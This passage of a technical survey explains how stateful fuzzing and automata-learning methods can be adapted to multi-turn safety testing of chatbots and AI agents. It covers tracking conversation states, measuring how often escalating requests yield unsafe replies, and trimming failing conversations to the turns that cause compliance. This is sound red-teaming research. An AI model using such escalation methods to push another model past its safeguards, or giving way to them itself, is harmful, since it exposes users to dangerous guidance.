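Passive methods need some way to recognise a state in a recording. The easiest is to read it from the system's response. File-transfer servers begin every response with a number, such as 230 for a successful login, and the fuzzer AFLNet treats each number as a state. Jiang and colleagues point out that AFLNet's users have to write a script to extract these numbers for each new protocol.

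*STATEAFL* (Natella, 2021) identifies a more basic problem, that a response code often describes only the outcome of the last request. In one test on LightFTP, a small file server, the server returned five different codes after commands that left it in the same state, so AFLNet counted one state as five. AFLNet's approach can also miss a change of state, because a web server may return the code 200 both when a request reads a page and when it changes stored data, although only the change affects what happens later.

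Natella's fuzzer, StateAFL, infers states from the server's memory instead. After each exchange, it takes a snapshot of the data that outlives the exchange, such as the login status and the current folder. It converts the snapshot to a fuzzy hash, a short code that changes only slightly when the data changes slightly, and counts snapshots with sufficiently similar hashes as the same state. To set the similarity threshold, StateAFL first runs identical inputs several times and measures how much the hashes vary, since that variation must be noise. It uses the 90th percentile of that variation as the threshold.

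Inferring states from memory gave an average of 11 states on LightFTP, compared with 23 from response codes. On Bftpd, another file server, it gave 3 instead of 24. Natella writes that memory produced fewer states on almost all the servers, but the reported figures show fewer on 8 of 13 and more on the other 5. We would expect this mix if response codes sometimes split one state into several and sometimes merge different states, though some of the extra states inferred from memory may be noise.

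Memory snapshots can't reveal a state that the tests never reach. On OpenSSL, StateAFL found only one state besides its artificial starting point, while de Ruiter and Poll had found between 7 and 16, depending on the version. StateAFL alters recorded messages at random, which rarely produces a valid TLS handshake. De Ruiter and Poll found more states because their mapper could produce valid handshakes.

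The label "refused" is a response code in this sense. Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a weapon and then answers a question about cooking. The label changes from "refused" to "complied", but the chatbot may be no more willing to discuss weapons than before. Two conversations can also share the label "refused" when one ends after a single blunt request and the other after several helpful answers on related subjects. The same next message may get very different replies in the two conversations, as the large gap between persistent and escalating users suggests.

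L* avoids this mistake because it identifies a state by a whole row of the observation table, and "refused" is the content of only one cell. To find out which state a conversation is in, a tester has to send several fixed test messages after the same history and compare the full set of responses.

StateAFL infers states by grouping hashes of a program's memory snapshots. This is harder to do with a chat model, whose only memory is the conversation text. If the model's weights are public, a tester could instead group conversation histories by how similar the model's internal activations are.

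### Merging recorded dialogues

Alergia, which Rafael Carrasco and José Oncina published in 1994, learns states from recordings by comparing what tends to happen next. Take five short dialogues in which a user makes the same sort of request three times, and write R for a refusal and C for compliance:

RRR, RRC, RCC, CCC, CCC

Alergia first arranges the dialogues in a tree, with a node for each distinct beginning, and counts how often R or C comes next at each node. Three dialogues start with R and two with C. After R, two continue with R and one with C. After RR, one continues with R and one with C. After C, RC or CC, every dialogue that continues has C next.

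It then merges points in the tree that have similar continuations. Two points with n₁ and n₂ continuations, of which f₁ and f₂ are compliant, count as similar if

|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| < √(½ ln(2/α)) × (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂)

where α sets how strict the test is. The same test has to hold for the other continuations and for all the points further along the branches. Finally, Alergia adds up the counts in each merged group and converts them to probabilities.

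The natural model has two states. In the first, the chatbot complies 40% of the time and otherwise refuses. Once it complies, it moves to the second state, where it always complies. Five dialogues are too few for Alergia to find this model. At α = 0.05, it would separate the start from the point after C only if their proportions differed by more than about 1.57, and two proportions can't differ by more than 1. Alergia would therefore merge everything into a single state that complies 60% of the time.

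With 500 dialogues in the same proportions, that threshold falls to 0.16, below the actual difference of 0.6, so the two states stay separate. The compliance rates after one refusal (33%) and after two (50%) differ by 0.167, just under the threshold of 0.174 for those points, so Alergia still merges those two states. With 5,000 dialogues it would keep them separate and end up with four states. The number of states in a learned model therefore depends on the amount of data as well as on the chatbot, and a model learned from a small sample tends to miss gradual changes.

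### State models of AI agents

Researchers have recently applied these methods to agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by issuing commands and reading the results. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that tests computer security by trying to gain full control of a machine. The agent ran 20 times on each of 12 deliberately vulnerable machines, with at most 20 turns per run.

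Raw commands and their output vary too much for Alergia to find repetition, so a language model first simplified the recordings. It proposed categories for the actions and results, merged categories that meant the same thing, and labeled every step in every run with one action category and one result category. Alergia learned a separate model for each machine from these simplified sequences.

The models show patterns that are hard to see in a single run. On one machine, the agent regularly found a weakness that it could have used immediately, but it used it right away only 30% of the time and otherwise kept exploring. The probabilities are rough, however, because there are few steps per state. Two of the models had 57 and 41 states, and 20 runs of at most 20 turns contain no more than 400 steps, or about seven per state in the larger model.

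Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also tested whether a weaker agent could use the learned models. A program tracked the agent's position in the learned model and suggested one action at a time. With this help, one small language model's successes rose from 1 in 60 attempts to 23, and another's rose from 3 to 17. Written summaries of the most common successful path helped much less, and lowered the second language model's successes from 3 to 1. Tracking the state therefore seems to have helped, but the program also warned about repetition and dead ends, which may account for some of the gain. The experiment doesn't show how accurately the learned models predict new runs.

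*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler rule. It reduces every step of an agent's run to an activity, such as "search" or "edit", and merges all histories that end in the same activity. Across twelve public datasets, the resulting models had 7–43 states and could replay almost every step of runs that weren't used to build them.

The way the models are built makes both results less impressive. The rule always produces one state per activity plus a starting state, and the researchers defined between 6 and 42 activities, so the models had to be small. A model built this way can also replay any run in which each pair of neighbouring activities has occurred before. Still, the models capture something about the order of steps, since they rejected at least 99.9% of real runs whose steps the researchers had shuffled, on the datasets where they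 tried this. Features based on the states also helped to predict which runs would fail. On the dataset where the predictor did best, it gave a failed run a higher risk score than a successful one 94% of the time.

But merging by last activity repeats the mistake that Natella warns about. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their model is too permissive whenever two histories end in the same activity but continue differently. They also cite E. Mark Gold's 1967 proof that no method can, in general, identify the true machine from examples of its behaviour alone. The absence of a sequence from a recording doesn't prove that it is impossible, but an active learner can at least try it.

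### The simplest state model of a conversation

The simplest state model of a conversation treats the label of the last reply as the state and counts how often each label follows another. Jamil and Schmitt (2026) provide the data for such a model in *TAF-MED*. They used a language model to generate 500 three-turn scenarios, which they reviewed and revised with two physicians. In each scenario, a user describes a serious medical problem, says they intend to treat it themselves and asks about medication. In the next two turns, the user asks again in a different way. They ran every scenario on eight language models, which gave 4,000 conversations.

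GPT-4o labelled each reply safe, leaky (it disclosed relevant information without recommending anything) or unsafe (it gave guidance the user could act on). An unsafe reply appeared in 71.6% of conversations. Of the conversations that began with a safe reply, 61.4% later turned unsafe. The table shows how often each label followed another. The figures for turn 3 come from adding up the published counts of complete conversations.

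| Last reply | Conversations | Next safe | Next leaky | Next unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 safe | 2,915 | 37.5% | 8.9% | 53.7% |
| Turn 1 leaky | 31 | 29.0% | 6.5% | 64.5% |
| Turn 1 unsafe | 1,054 | 7.7% | 3.5% | 88.8% |
| Turn 2 safe | 1,182 | 77.5% | 10.4% | 12.1% |
| Turn 2 leaky | 297 | 40.7% | 22.6% | 36.7% |
| Turn 2 unsafe | 2,521 | 19.6% | 6.2% | 74.2% |

An unsafe reply followed 53.7% of safe replies at turn 1 but only 12.1% of safe replies at turn 2. If the last label were the state, these rates would be about equal, at least for similar follow-up questions. The conversations that were still safe at turn 2 had already stayed safe through one follow-up, so they include a larger share of cautious models and of scenarios that models handle well.

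A more direct test shows that two conversations with the same last label can carry quite different risks of an unsafe next reply. Among conversations with an unsafe reply at turn 2, the next reply was unsafe 66.3% of the time if turn 1 had been safe (1,038 of 1,565) and 87.5% of the time if turn 1 had been unsafe (819 of 936). The difference was in the same direction in all eight models. Mistakes by the judge can't explain it, because the physicians also checked a sample of the replies and agreed with 98% of the judge's unsafe labels.

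Some scenarios may be more likely to draw unsafe replies at every turn, so this doesn't prove that the first unsafe reply caused the later ones. Which explanation is right makes little difference for a state model, because the scenario is part of the history and the last label leaves it out.

The corresponding comparison for safe replies is less clear. An unsafe reply followed in 12.0% of conversations that had been safe twice and in 14.8% of those that had gone from unsafe to safe, but the second group had only 81 conversations. These percentages are also averages over the eight models, which differ widely, so a tester needs a separate table for each model. After two safe replies, Grok 4.3 gave an unsafe one in 5 of 286 conversations, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 17 of 27.

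The table also leaves out what the user said. Jamil and Schmitt used seven kinds of follow-up question. After a safe first reply, 21.5% of questions about getting the medicine from a pharmacy led to an unsafe answer, compared with 79.9% of questions about what other people take. A useful state model therefore needs separate transition probabilities for each kind of message.

### Adapting active learning to a chatbot

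The seven kinds of question are message classes, and a tester has to choose a set of such classes before running L* on a chatbot. Adding classes lets the tester find more failures but increases the number of queries. Maehren and colleagues faced the same trade-off when learning state models of TLS servers over the internet. They started with only the messages needed for a normal connection and added the rest in stages, keeping all the earlier answers, so they still had a smaller model if learning failed at a later stage.

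The mapper for a chatbot turns a class such as "asks for more detail" into a message and assigns a label to the reply. In TLS, the specification largely determines what each message contains, but a request for more detail can be worded in many ways, and some may work much better than others. If the mapper always uses the same wording, the tester learns only about that wording. If a language model writes a new version each time, the tester can't easily tell whether a reply differs because the wording changed or because the chatbot's replies vary anyway. One compromise is to write a fixed set of versions for each class and record which one the mapper used, so that the tester can later split a class if the chatbot responds differently to its versions.

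L* assumes that the same sequence of inputs always gets the same answer. Internet servers sometimes break this rule because of delays or because several machines share the work. When Maehren and colleagues got conflicting answers, they repeated the sequence seven times, kept the most common result and restarted the learning algorithm. That makes sense when the variation is noise, but in a chatbot the variation is part of what the tester wants to measure. If a model complied with a request 30% of the time, a majority vote over seven attempts would have an 87% chance of recording a refusal.

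A better target is a Markov decision process. For each state s and message class i, it gives the probability P(o, s′ | s, i) that the system responds with label o and moves to state s′. Martin Tappler, one of the researchers behind ATLAS, and colleagues developed a version of L* for such systems. It fills each cell of the observation table with label frequencies and treats two rows as the same if a statistical test finds no clear difference between them. Since identical messages can lead to different states, each row must list the labels received as well as the messages sent. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues point to IoAlergia as the passive counterpart.

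Estimating the frequencies takes many samples. Under the Alergia test at α = 0.05, two cells whose compliance rates differ by 50 percentage points need about 30 samples each before the difference exceeds the threshold. For a gap of 10 points, they need about 740 each. The smallest set of membership queries in the TLS study was 350. Repeating each query that many times would take roughly 10,000 samples for the 50-point gap and 260,000 for the 10-point gap, not counting those needed to check the guessed model.

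Sharma, Mittal and Hu (2026), in *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples*, argue that active learning is impractical for AI agents because it needs too many queries. For example, when an agent operates software through its normal interface, a tester can't run thousands of experiments on the live product. Their method instead learns from 2–10 recordings of successful runs by identifying the steps that every successful run must include. With three recordings of one task, it correctly separated successes from failures in 25 further runs.

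The objection is much weaker for a chatbot that only exchanges text. Each query uses some computing time but changes nothing in the outside world, the tester can reset the system by sending an empty history, and many sessions can run at once. The tester can also save the history of a real session and resend it with a different final message. The saved text serves the same purpose as a protocol fuzzer's snapshot. If a state occurs in 1% of sessions, the tester needs to reach it only once to take hundreds of samples from it. Those samples describe one history, though, so a careful tester would save several for each state.

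Sharma and colleagues' approach also requires examples of correct behaviour that share steps. It suits a task with a definite end point better than a search for unknown failures, where the tester doesn't know which steps are relevant.

Resetting a system takes little work only if the reset is complete. Maehren and colleagues included a TLS feature that lets a client resume an earlier session. After one successful handshake, reconnecting no longer returned the server to its original state, and the learner found near-duplicates of most of the normal states. A chatbot that saves memories between sessions would have the same effect. If an agent sends emails or edits files, the tester also has to restore whatever those actions changed, so Sharma and colleagues' objection largely applies again.

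A company can change the model behind a chatbot without notice during a long series of tests. The learner's table would then mix old and new answers, and the inferred state model might represent a difference between versions as a difference between states. The danger is greatest for methods that reuse earlier answers. In the study by Maehren and colleagues, stored answers covered an average of 99.79% of the learner's requests.

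TLS research also suggests a way to detect such changes. De Ruiter and Poll noticed that every implementation they tested had a different state model, so the model could serve as a fingerprint. Janssen (2021) developed this idea in *Fingerprinting TLS Implementations Using Model Learning*, using models of more than 200 versions of two major implementations. A chatbot tester could choose a few saved histories, send the same messages after them at regular intervals and look for changes in the label frequencies. Because the replies are random, this would catch a large change quickly but might miss a small one. If a company offers a fixed version of its model, using that is simpler.

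### Histories that should not have been merged

The hardest problem, even when conversations are easy to reset, is that a state model may group together histories that lead to different behavior. This can happen at any stage. A message class may combine wordings that have different effects, a label such as "refused" may cover both a firm refusal and one that invites another attempt, and a statistical test with too few samples may merge two distinct states.

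More testing can reveal a bad merge but can't rule one out. The guarantee that de Ruiter and Poll relied on assumes a limit on the number of undiscovered states, and they note that their method would miss a backdoor that opens only after the same message has arrived 100 times. Nobody knows a reasonable limit for a chatbot. The guarantee also covers only sequences of the chosen message classes, so it doesn't apply to a request outside those classes.

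Repairing a bad merge is also harder than in TLS. When L* finds a counterexample on a deterministic server, one of its endings separates the two wrongly merged states, and the learner adds that ending to its table. When two supposedly equivalent conversations turn out differently, the cause could be a detail in the history, the wording of the last message, an error by the judge or chance. The tester can rule out chance by taking more samples, and wording by reusing the exact text, but many details of the history could still matter. A model that recorded all of them would again have one state for each conversation. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues leave open whether a useful model should cover all of an agent's behaviour coarsely or part of it in detail.

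## Generating message sequences and exploring the states

A tester who has a state model, even a rough one, still has to decide which messages to send. Fuzzers usually start from recorded sessions, change them, and keep the changes that lead to something new. Model-based testing instead derives the sequences from the model in advance.

### How AFLNet searches

*AFLNET* (Pham, Böhme and Roychoudhury, 2020) extends AFL, a popular fuzzer for programs that read files. AFL can test a server if someone joins a session's messages into one file, but it then changes every part of the file equally often, so many of the altered sessions fail at the opening messages and never reach the later ones.

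AFLNet treats a session as a list of messages. It sends the recorded messages one at a time, notes the response code after each, and builds a state model from the codes. It then repeats six steps:

1. Choose a state, favouring those that few tests have reached and those that have led to new behaviour before.
2. Choose a stored sequence that reaches this state, preferably a short and fast one.
3. Split the sequence into a prefix that brings the server to the state, a middle part that the server receives while in that state, and a suffix containing the rest.
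4. Change only the middle part, by inserting, deleting, duplicating or replacing whole messages, or by altering bytes within them.
5. Send the prefix, the changed part and the suffix to a freshly started server.
6. Keep the new sequence if it produced a new state or transition, or ran a new branch of the server's code.

The suffix is necessary because a changed message may have no visible effect until later. For example, the faulty login server responded correctly to the new name, and its mistake became visible only at the next message.

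Pham and colleagues illustrate the loop with the file server LightFTP. In the recording, a user logs in, creates a folder and quits. AFLNet selects the state reached after the user name is sent, then changes the password. The server responds with code 530, "not logged in", and gives the same code for the request in the suffix to create the folder. Code 530 is new, so AFLNet stores the sequence and can change it again later.

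Storing sequences lets a fuzzer build on partial discoveries. *AFLNet Five Years Later* (Meng, Pham and colleagues, 2024) describes a shortcut that the developers of Live555, a video-streaming server, had created by accident. The shortcut let a client go straight from the initial state to playing a video. AFLNet found it by chance, kept the sequence, and eventually turned that sequence into one that exposed a critical security flaw. BooFuzz, which generates messages from a hand-written model of the protocol, missed the shortcut.

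In 24-hour runs on LightFTP and Live555, AFLNet covered an average of 60% more code branches than BooFuzz. On LightFTP, it also clearly beat a version of AFL that could send network messages but didn't track states. The two were about level on Live555, which has fewer important states and needs shorter sequences to reach them. Tracking state therefore seems to help most when the interesting behaviour comes after several correct messages in a row, as in gradual escalation in a chatbot conversation.

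### What later fuzzers count as a state

Code coverage can miss the order of messages. *Stateful Greybox Fuzzing* (Ba, Böhme and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from the web server H2O, which has to receive a header before it can process data. A fuzzer runs the code for handling both types of message whichever it sends first, so coverage doesn't distinguish the two orders. But only the correct order brings the fuzzer close to the code that processes the data.

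SGFuzz, a fuzzer by Ba and colleagues, reads the state from the program's own variables. Programmers tend to give states names, such as IDLE or READY, and Ba and colleagues found named states in all 50 widely used protocol implementations they examined. SGFuzz records every change to such a variable in a tree, where each path from the root is a different series of states. It spends more effort on inputs that pass through rarely visited points in the tree. If a share q of the points on an input's path have had fewer visits than average, SGFuzz multiplies the effort by 1 + q. It also spends more effort on inputs whose variants often take a different path, up to ten times the normal amount.

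On eight programs, SGFuzz produced an average of 34 times as many distinct state sequences as LibFuzzer, the fuzzer it extends. The ratio ranged from 1.4 on OpenSSL to 97 on Curl. But SGFuzz found known state-dependent bugs only about twice as fast. Counting sequences favors SGFuzz, because it is designed to add sequences to the same tree that Ba and colleagues used to count them.

In H2O, only 22 of the 43 variables with named values represented a state, while the others held error codes or settings. The fuzzer NSFuzz looks for state variables inside the loop that handles requests and lets the user mark the right ones. *APFuzz* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) adds a 30-minute trial run and mainly keeps variables that take between three and nine values. It also uses a language model to work out the format of binary messages, so that it can change one field at a time.

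Wang and colleagues compared several fuzzers on 13 servers. On average, APFuzz covered 10.0% more branches than AFLNet and NSFuzz covered 8.6% more, while StateAFL, which infers states from memory, covered 0.3% fewer.

Better state models can't explain all of APFuzz's gain. On three of the servers, its model had only one state, so the fuzzer had no other state to choose. Coverage still rose by 15%, 16% and 36% on these servers, which account for about half of the average gain. Speed is a more likely cause, since APFuzz ran 3 to 17 times as many tests per second as AFLNet on these servers. HNPFuzzer, which mainly makes AFLNet faster, gained 34% on one of the three servers and 11% on another.

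The rule for choosing the next state also seems to matter less than one might expect. *State Selection Algorithms and Their Impact on The Performance of Stateful Network Protocol Fuzzing* (Liu, Pham and colleagues, 2021) compared three rules on six servers: choosing at random, taking the states in turn, and AFLNet's preference for neglected or productive states. After 24 hours, the coverage they achieved was within 1.2% of each other.

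Liu and colleagues suspected that response codes were too coarse to show which states were promising. They built an alternative that distinguishes states by the path leading to them and uses tree search to divide its effort between promising and neglected paths. It did better on some servers but not significantly better overall. One explanation they offer is that AFLNet ran only about 20 sequences per second, hundreds of times fewer than AFL runs on ordinary programs, so a sophisticated rule had little data to work with. Chatbots are slower still, and each reply costs money. A tester should probably begin by giving every state the same number of trials and put more thought into defining the states.

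### Deriving tests from a state model

The simplest systematic test is a transition tour, a series of messages that exercises every transition at least once. The login server has twelve transitions, and this tour covers them in fourteen messages:

password, read file, log out, name, name, read file, password, password, read file, name, log out, name, password, log out

The faulty server passes this test because the tour covers all the transitions without checking which state each one leads to. The tenth message is the new name that should end Alice's login, but the server wrongly stays in the Logged in state. The next message, "log out", gets the response "bye" in every state, so it doesn't reveal the error.

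The W-method, which Tsun Chow published in 1978, adds that check. It combines three ingredients:

- **Access sequences.** There is one for each state. For the login server, they are the empty sequence, "name", and "name, password".
- **Every input.** The tester extends each access sequence by each of the four inputs. Together with the empty sequence, this gives a set P of 13 sequences.
- **Distinguishing suffixes.** This is a set W of continuations chosen so that any two states respond differently to at least one of them. Here "password" and "read file" are enough, because only the Named state responds to "password" with "welcome" and only the Logged in state responds to "read file" with the file.

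Joining every sequence in P to every suffix in W gives 26 tests. One of them, "name, password, name, read file", exposes the fault.

The method comes with a guarantee. Suppose the server always responds in the same way to the same sequence, resets completely between tests, and has no more states than the model. If it passes all 26 tests, it will match the model on every possible sequence of these inputs, however long. To allow for up to k extra states, the tester inserts every series of up to k inputs before the suffix:

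T = P · (I⁰ ∪ I¹ ∪ … ∪ Iᵏ) · W

Here Iʲ is the set of all sequences of j inputs, and the dots mean joining each sequence on the left to each one on the right. The login server needs 26 tests with no extra states, 106 with one, 426 with two and about 28 million with ten. The number grows exponentially because a hidden state might be reachable only through one particular sequence of inputs, like the combination to a lock. Trying a wrong sequence doesn't help the tester find the right one, so the tester has to try them all.

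The method would require about 49,000 tests for a chatbot with 20 message classes, a three-state model of the same shape, and two extra states. At 30 samples per test, that is nearly 1.5 million conversations. Even then, the guarantee wouldn't hold, because the chatbot's replies are random.

But the tester can still check the state after every transition, which is easier on a chatbot than on a server. Sending a distinguishing suffix to a server may change its state, so the tester has to start again before trying the next one. With a chatbot, the tester can copy the history, send each suffix to a separate copy, and then continue the original conversation. For a model the size of the login server's, a tour with two checks after every message needs 14 messages and 28 checks, not counting repeats to allow for randomness.

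### Replaying the start of a conversation

Both AFLNet and the W-method assume that the same prefix always leads to the same state, as Meng and colleagues state explicitly. This assumption fails for a chatbot because its replies are random.

One option is live replay, in which the tester sends the recorded user messages to a new session and lets the model write new replies. The recorded messages may not fit the new replies. For example, the third message might answer a question that the model asked only in the recording. A simulated user can rewrite each message to fit the latest reply while keeping it in the same message class, but the input is then no longer identical to the recording.

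The messages in AFLNet's suffix cause the same difficulty, because the user wrote them before the tester changed the middle of the conversation. *InterceptFuzz* (2026) describes a fuzzer that replays a recorded prefix, delivers a new message, and observes what the program does next. A chatbot, however, waits for the user's next message, so the tester would need a simulated user to continue the conversation.

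The other option is to resend a saved history, including the model's earlier replies, so that every test starts from the same conversation. *SNPSFuzzer* (2022) does the equivalent with server snapshots.

Let a be the probability that a series of user messages leads to a certain kind of history, and b the probability of a harmful reply after that history. Live replay estimates a × b, while sampling from a saved history estimates b alone. If a is 2% and b is 60%, then a × b is 1.2%, so a hundred live replays would probably produce one such failure or none. A hundred samples from the saved history would produce about sixty.

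Reporting only the 60% would exaggerate the risk to an ordinary user. But even the 1.2% matters if an attacker can restart the conversation, because they would need only 83 attempts on average to succeed. A tester therefore needs both numbers, and can use live replay to measure how often the state occurs and saved histories to study what happens in it.

Saved histories also go out of date. After an update, the model may no longer write the replies they contain, so the tester would be measuring its reaction to replies it wouldn't give. Rerunning the live replay after each update shows whether users can still reach the state.

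### Changing what the user says

AFLNet alters both bytes and whole messages. The equivalents for a chatbot are changes of wording, such as a paraphrase or a spelling mistake, and changes of meaning, such as a different request, a new fact or a missing turn. A server may reject a malformed message, but a chatbot will respond to almost anything, so few variants are invalid. Many of them, however, lead to much the same conversation.

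Rewording a request can change its meaning. A paraphrase that makes a request sound more suspicious, as with the two requests to o3, may move it to a different message class. Masserini (2026) writes in *Multi-Level Testing of Conversational AI Systems* that users can phrase the same request in virtually unlimited ways, and that the ability to explore conversations systematically remains limited.

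Test generators already exist for task-based chatbots, which do things such as book rooms or convert currencies. The developers of these chatbots define intents (what a user may want) and entities (the values a user may supply, such as a type of appointment). *Test Case Generation for Dialogflow Task-Based Chatbots* (Rapisarda, Clerissi and colleagues, 2025) compares three generators on seven chatbots built with Google's Dialogflow platform. Botium assembles conversations from the example phrases in the chatbot's files and predicts the replies from the same files. Charm adds variations in wording, using synonyms and translation into another language and back.

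The researchers' tool, CTG, starts with Botium's conversations and runs them with the real chatbot. It adds a branch wherever the user could say something else and records the chatbot's actual replies as the expected ones. Between tests, it undoes side effects such as calendar entries. For the currency converter, Botium produced a test that began with "now into Euros", which means nothing without an amount. CTG's version began with a request to convert 30 dollars.

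Rapisarda and colleagues ran every test 15 times and checked the failures by hand. They judged 95% of CTG's tests correct, compared with 82% of Charm's and 61% of Botium's. But almost four-fifths of CTG's tests came from two chatbots, and on two others CTG did worse than both of the other tools. If each chatbot counts equally, the averages are 88% for CTG, 83% for Charm and 74% for Botium.

They then made 97 altered copies of the chatbots, each with one deliberate fault. CTG's tests detected 57% of these faults, Botium's 47% and Charm's 45%. Charm came close to Botium with 106 tests instead of 525, so changing the wording can be quite efficient.

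*AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents based on large language models, which have no list of intents. It looks for boundaries, the conditions under which an agent should change its behaviour. For example, an airline's policy may require all flights in a reservation to be in the same cabin class. If a reservation has two flights, the agent should agree to move both to economy but refuse to move only one.

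AdaT² first holds 24 exploratory conversations with the agent and extracts the rules that the agent mentions in its replies. A language model writes a plain test for each of the top-ranked rules. AdaT² then combines rules with 91 general instructions, such as leaving out a required detail or approving only part of a proposal. One domain had 11,466 possible combinations but a budget of 400 attempts. To decide which combinations to try, AdaT² chooses rules unlike those it has already combined and learns from earlier attempts which instructions tend to produce usable tests.

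AdaT² detected all eight policy faults planted in an airline agent and four of the eight planted in a retail agent. AgentEval, an earlier method that derives tests from a map of the agent's activities, detected five in the airline agent and two in the retail agent. AdaT² had more than three times as many tests, so the comparison doesn't show that its individual tests were better. On the unaltered agents in four domains, an expert confirmed a fault in 12 runs of AdaT²'s 1,176 tests and in 6 runs of AgentEval's 350, so AgentEval found more per test.

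A simpler baseline also did well. Lin and colleagues gave a language model the exploratory conversations, but no list of rules, and asked it to write boundary tests. For equal numbers of tests, the baseline covered at least as many boundaries as AdaT²'s plain tests, and it detected six airline faults and one retail fault. But it stopped after 83 to 126 tests because it found nothing further to test. AdaT²'s extra steps therefore seem most useful to a tester who wants a large set of tests.

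CTG and AdaT² are limited for safety testing because both learn the expected behaviour from the chatbot itself. If it consistently gives a harmful reply, they may record that reply as correct. AdaT² also gives its instructions less credit when a test fails, because a failure may mean the test was badly written. This makes sense for an agent that usually follows its policy, but a tester searching for harmful replies would want to reward failures.

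### Whether coverage predicts failures

A language model runs much the same code whatever the user writes, so testers learn almost nothing about a conversation from code coverage. They can instead measure coverage of states, transitions, topics or policy boundaries, or how much a reply differs from earlier ones. A coverage measure is most useful if tests that score higher on it also find more failures.

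Even code coverage is an imperfect guide to how many bugs a fuzzer will find. When Wang and colleagues compared fuzzers on the TinyDTLS server, HNPFuzzer covered 11% more branches than AFLNet but found two distinct crashes to AFLNet's three. StateAFL covered 2% fewer branches than AFLNet and found four. These crash counts are small, but SGFuzz had a similar mismatch, with a 34-fold increase in state sequences and only a twofold increase in the speed of finding bugs.

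Rapisarda and colleagues' results let us check topic coverage directly. The table shows how many seeded faults each generator found and, in brackets, the share of intents its tests covered.

| Chatbot | Seeded faults | Botium | Charm | CTG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-commerce | 22 | 10 (91%) | 11 (36%) | 10 (91%) |
| Room reservation | 16 | 9 (83%) | 7 (50%) | 11 (83%) |
| Weather forecast | 13 | 5 (50%) | 7 (50%) | 6 (50%) |
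| Currency converter | 6 | 3 (66%) | 3 (66%) | 3 (66%) |
| Temperature converter | 16 | 6 (60%) | 6 (60%) | 8 (60%) |
| Appointments | 12 | 5 (66%) | 4 (66%) | 7 (66%) |
| News | 12 | 8 (66%) | 6 (66%) | 10 (66%) |

On five of the seven chatbots, all three generators covered the same share of intents, yet on four of those five they found different numbers of faults. On the e-commerce chatbot, Charm covered far fewer intents than the others but found one more fault. The room reservation chatbot was the only one where covering more intents went with finding more faults, and even there CTG and Botium had equal coverage but found different numbers of faults.

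Counting boundaries doesn't work much better. AdaT² covered 147 boundaries of the banking agent and 71 of the retail agent, but the expert confirmed a fault in one banking run and nine retail runs. The retail agent may have more faults. In the airline domain, AdaT² covered 75 boundaries and AgentEval 71, which is too small a difference to explain why one detected eight seeded faults and the other five.

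AgentEval missed three airline faults mainly because it had few tests of the boundaries they affected (0, 3 and 1, compared with AdaT²'s 7, 13 and 13). So coverage is useful for finding untested parts of a policy, even if a high total is a poor guide to how many failures the tests will find. Lin and colleagues also found that both methods tested both sides of fewer than a quarter of their boundaries. This matters because an agent that refuses every cabin change would pass a test that checks only forbidden changes.

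Novelty is attractive because it needs no list of states or topics, but AFLNet's rule of keeping anything new would fail on a chatbot, since almost every reply is new text. AdaT² measures novelty by converting each rule into a vector that represents its meaning. The novelty of a rule h is

v(h) = 1 − max cos(e_h, e_h′)

where e_h is the vector for h, cos is the cosine similarity between two vectors, and the maximum is over the rules h′ that AdaT² has already used in a combined test. A tester could apply the same formula to replies.

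In Lin and colleagues' experiments, AdaT²'s combined tests covered about 17 boundaries that the plain tests missed, compared with about 14 when a program chose the rules and instructions at random. Both approaches averaged no more than one failing test per run, so the experiment can't show whether novelty helps to find failures. Six other selection methods that learned from earlier attempts performed about as well as AdaT². The state-selection rules that Liu and colleagues compared also performed similarly to one another. Rewarding novelty also risks favoring a change of subject, because a conversation that moves from weapons to cooking produces very different replies without coming any closer to a harmful one.

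None of these experiments measured harmful replies from a general chatbot, so the best measure for that purpose is an open question. For now, a sensible choice is to count how often the tests have sent each message class in each state, because replies are random and one visit may not be enough. If a transition leads to a harmful reply 5% of the time, a single visit has a 95% chance of missing it, but a conventional coverage report would still mark the transition as tested.

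### Shortening a failing conversation

Searches often produce failing conversations with many irrelevant turns. AFLNet, unlike AFL, doesn't trim its inputs as it runs. *Stateful protocol fuzzing with statemap-based reverse state selection* (2024) reports that AFLNet's sequences therefore grow long and repetitive, and proposes cutting them at messages that end the connection. In SGFuzz, some crashes depend on state left over from earlier sessions, such as memory that the server never released. SGFuzz can save every input since the start and then remove inputs until it has a minimal list that still causes the crash.

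The usual method for shortening a failing input is delta debugging, which Andreas Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt described in 2002. A program removes large pieces first and then smaller ones, keeps each removal if the failure still occurs, and stops when removing any single remaining piece would make the failure disappear. In a conversation, the natural piece to remove is a turn, meaning a message and its reply.

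Suppose an eight-turn conversation ends with a request that the model grants 60% of the time when the tester resends the saved history. The tester keeps the request and tries removing earlier turns:

| Turns removed | Compliance with the final request | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| none | 60% | starting point |
| 1–4 | 5% | put them back |
| 5–7 | 57% | leave them out |
| 1, 2 and 5–7 | 61% | leave them out |
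| 1–3 and 5–7 | 6% | put turn 3 back |
| 1, 2 and 4–7 | 58% | leave them out |

Only turn 3 and the final request remain. With about 40 samples of each version, the tester would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 30%, so this example takes about 240 replies. The tester should then take new samples from the shortened conversation. Otherwise the estimate may be too high, because the tester kept the removals that happened to look best.

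Removing turns from a failing conversation has less predictable effects than removing inputs to a deterministic program. In the STAR experiments, keeping the last two turns produced less compliance than keeping only the last one. Removing one turn may therefore stop the failure, and removing a second may bring it back. The order of removal may also change which short version the tester ends up with, so it is worth trying several orders, including some that remove turns in pairs.

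A shortened history may contain replies that refer to missing turns. To check that the failure doesn't depend on these replies, the tester can send the remaining user messages in a new session and let the model write its own replies. If the model still complies, the short conversation is a realistic test that developers can repeat after each update. If it complies only when the saved replies are included, those replies were part of the cause.

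Shortening can also help repair a state model that has merged two different kinds of history. If the user claimed to be a doctor in turn 3, for example, the tester can add that claim to the behavioural summary and check whether it separates the conversations that fail from those that don't.

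## Deciding when a conversation has failed

The tester has to define failure before searching for it, because a chatbot keeps running normally after a harmful reply. By contrast, a fuzzer testing a server can detect a crash without knowing what the server was supposed to do.

### Replies, sessions and groups of sessions

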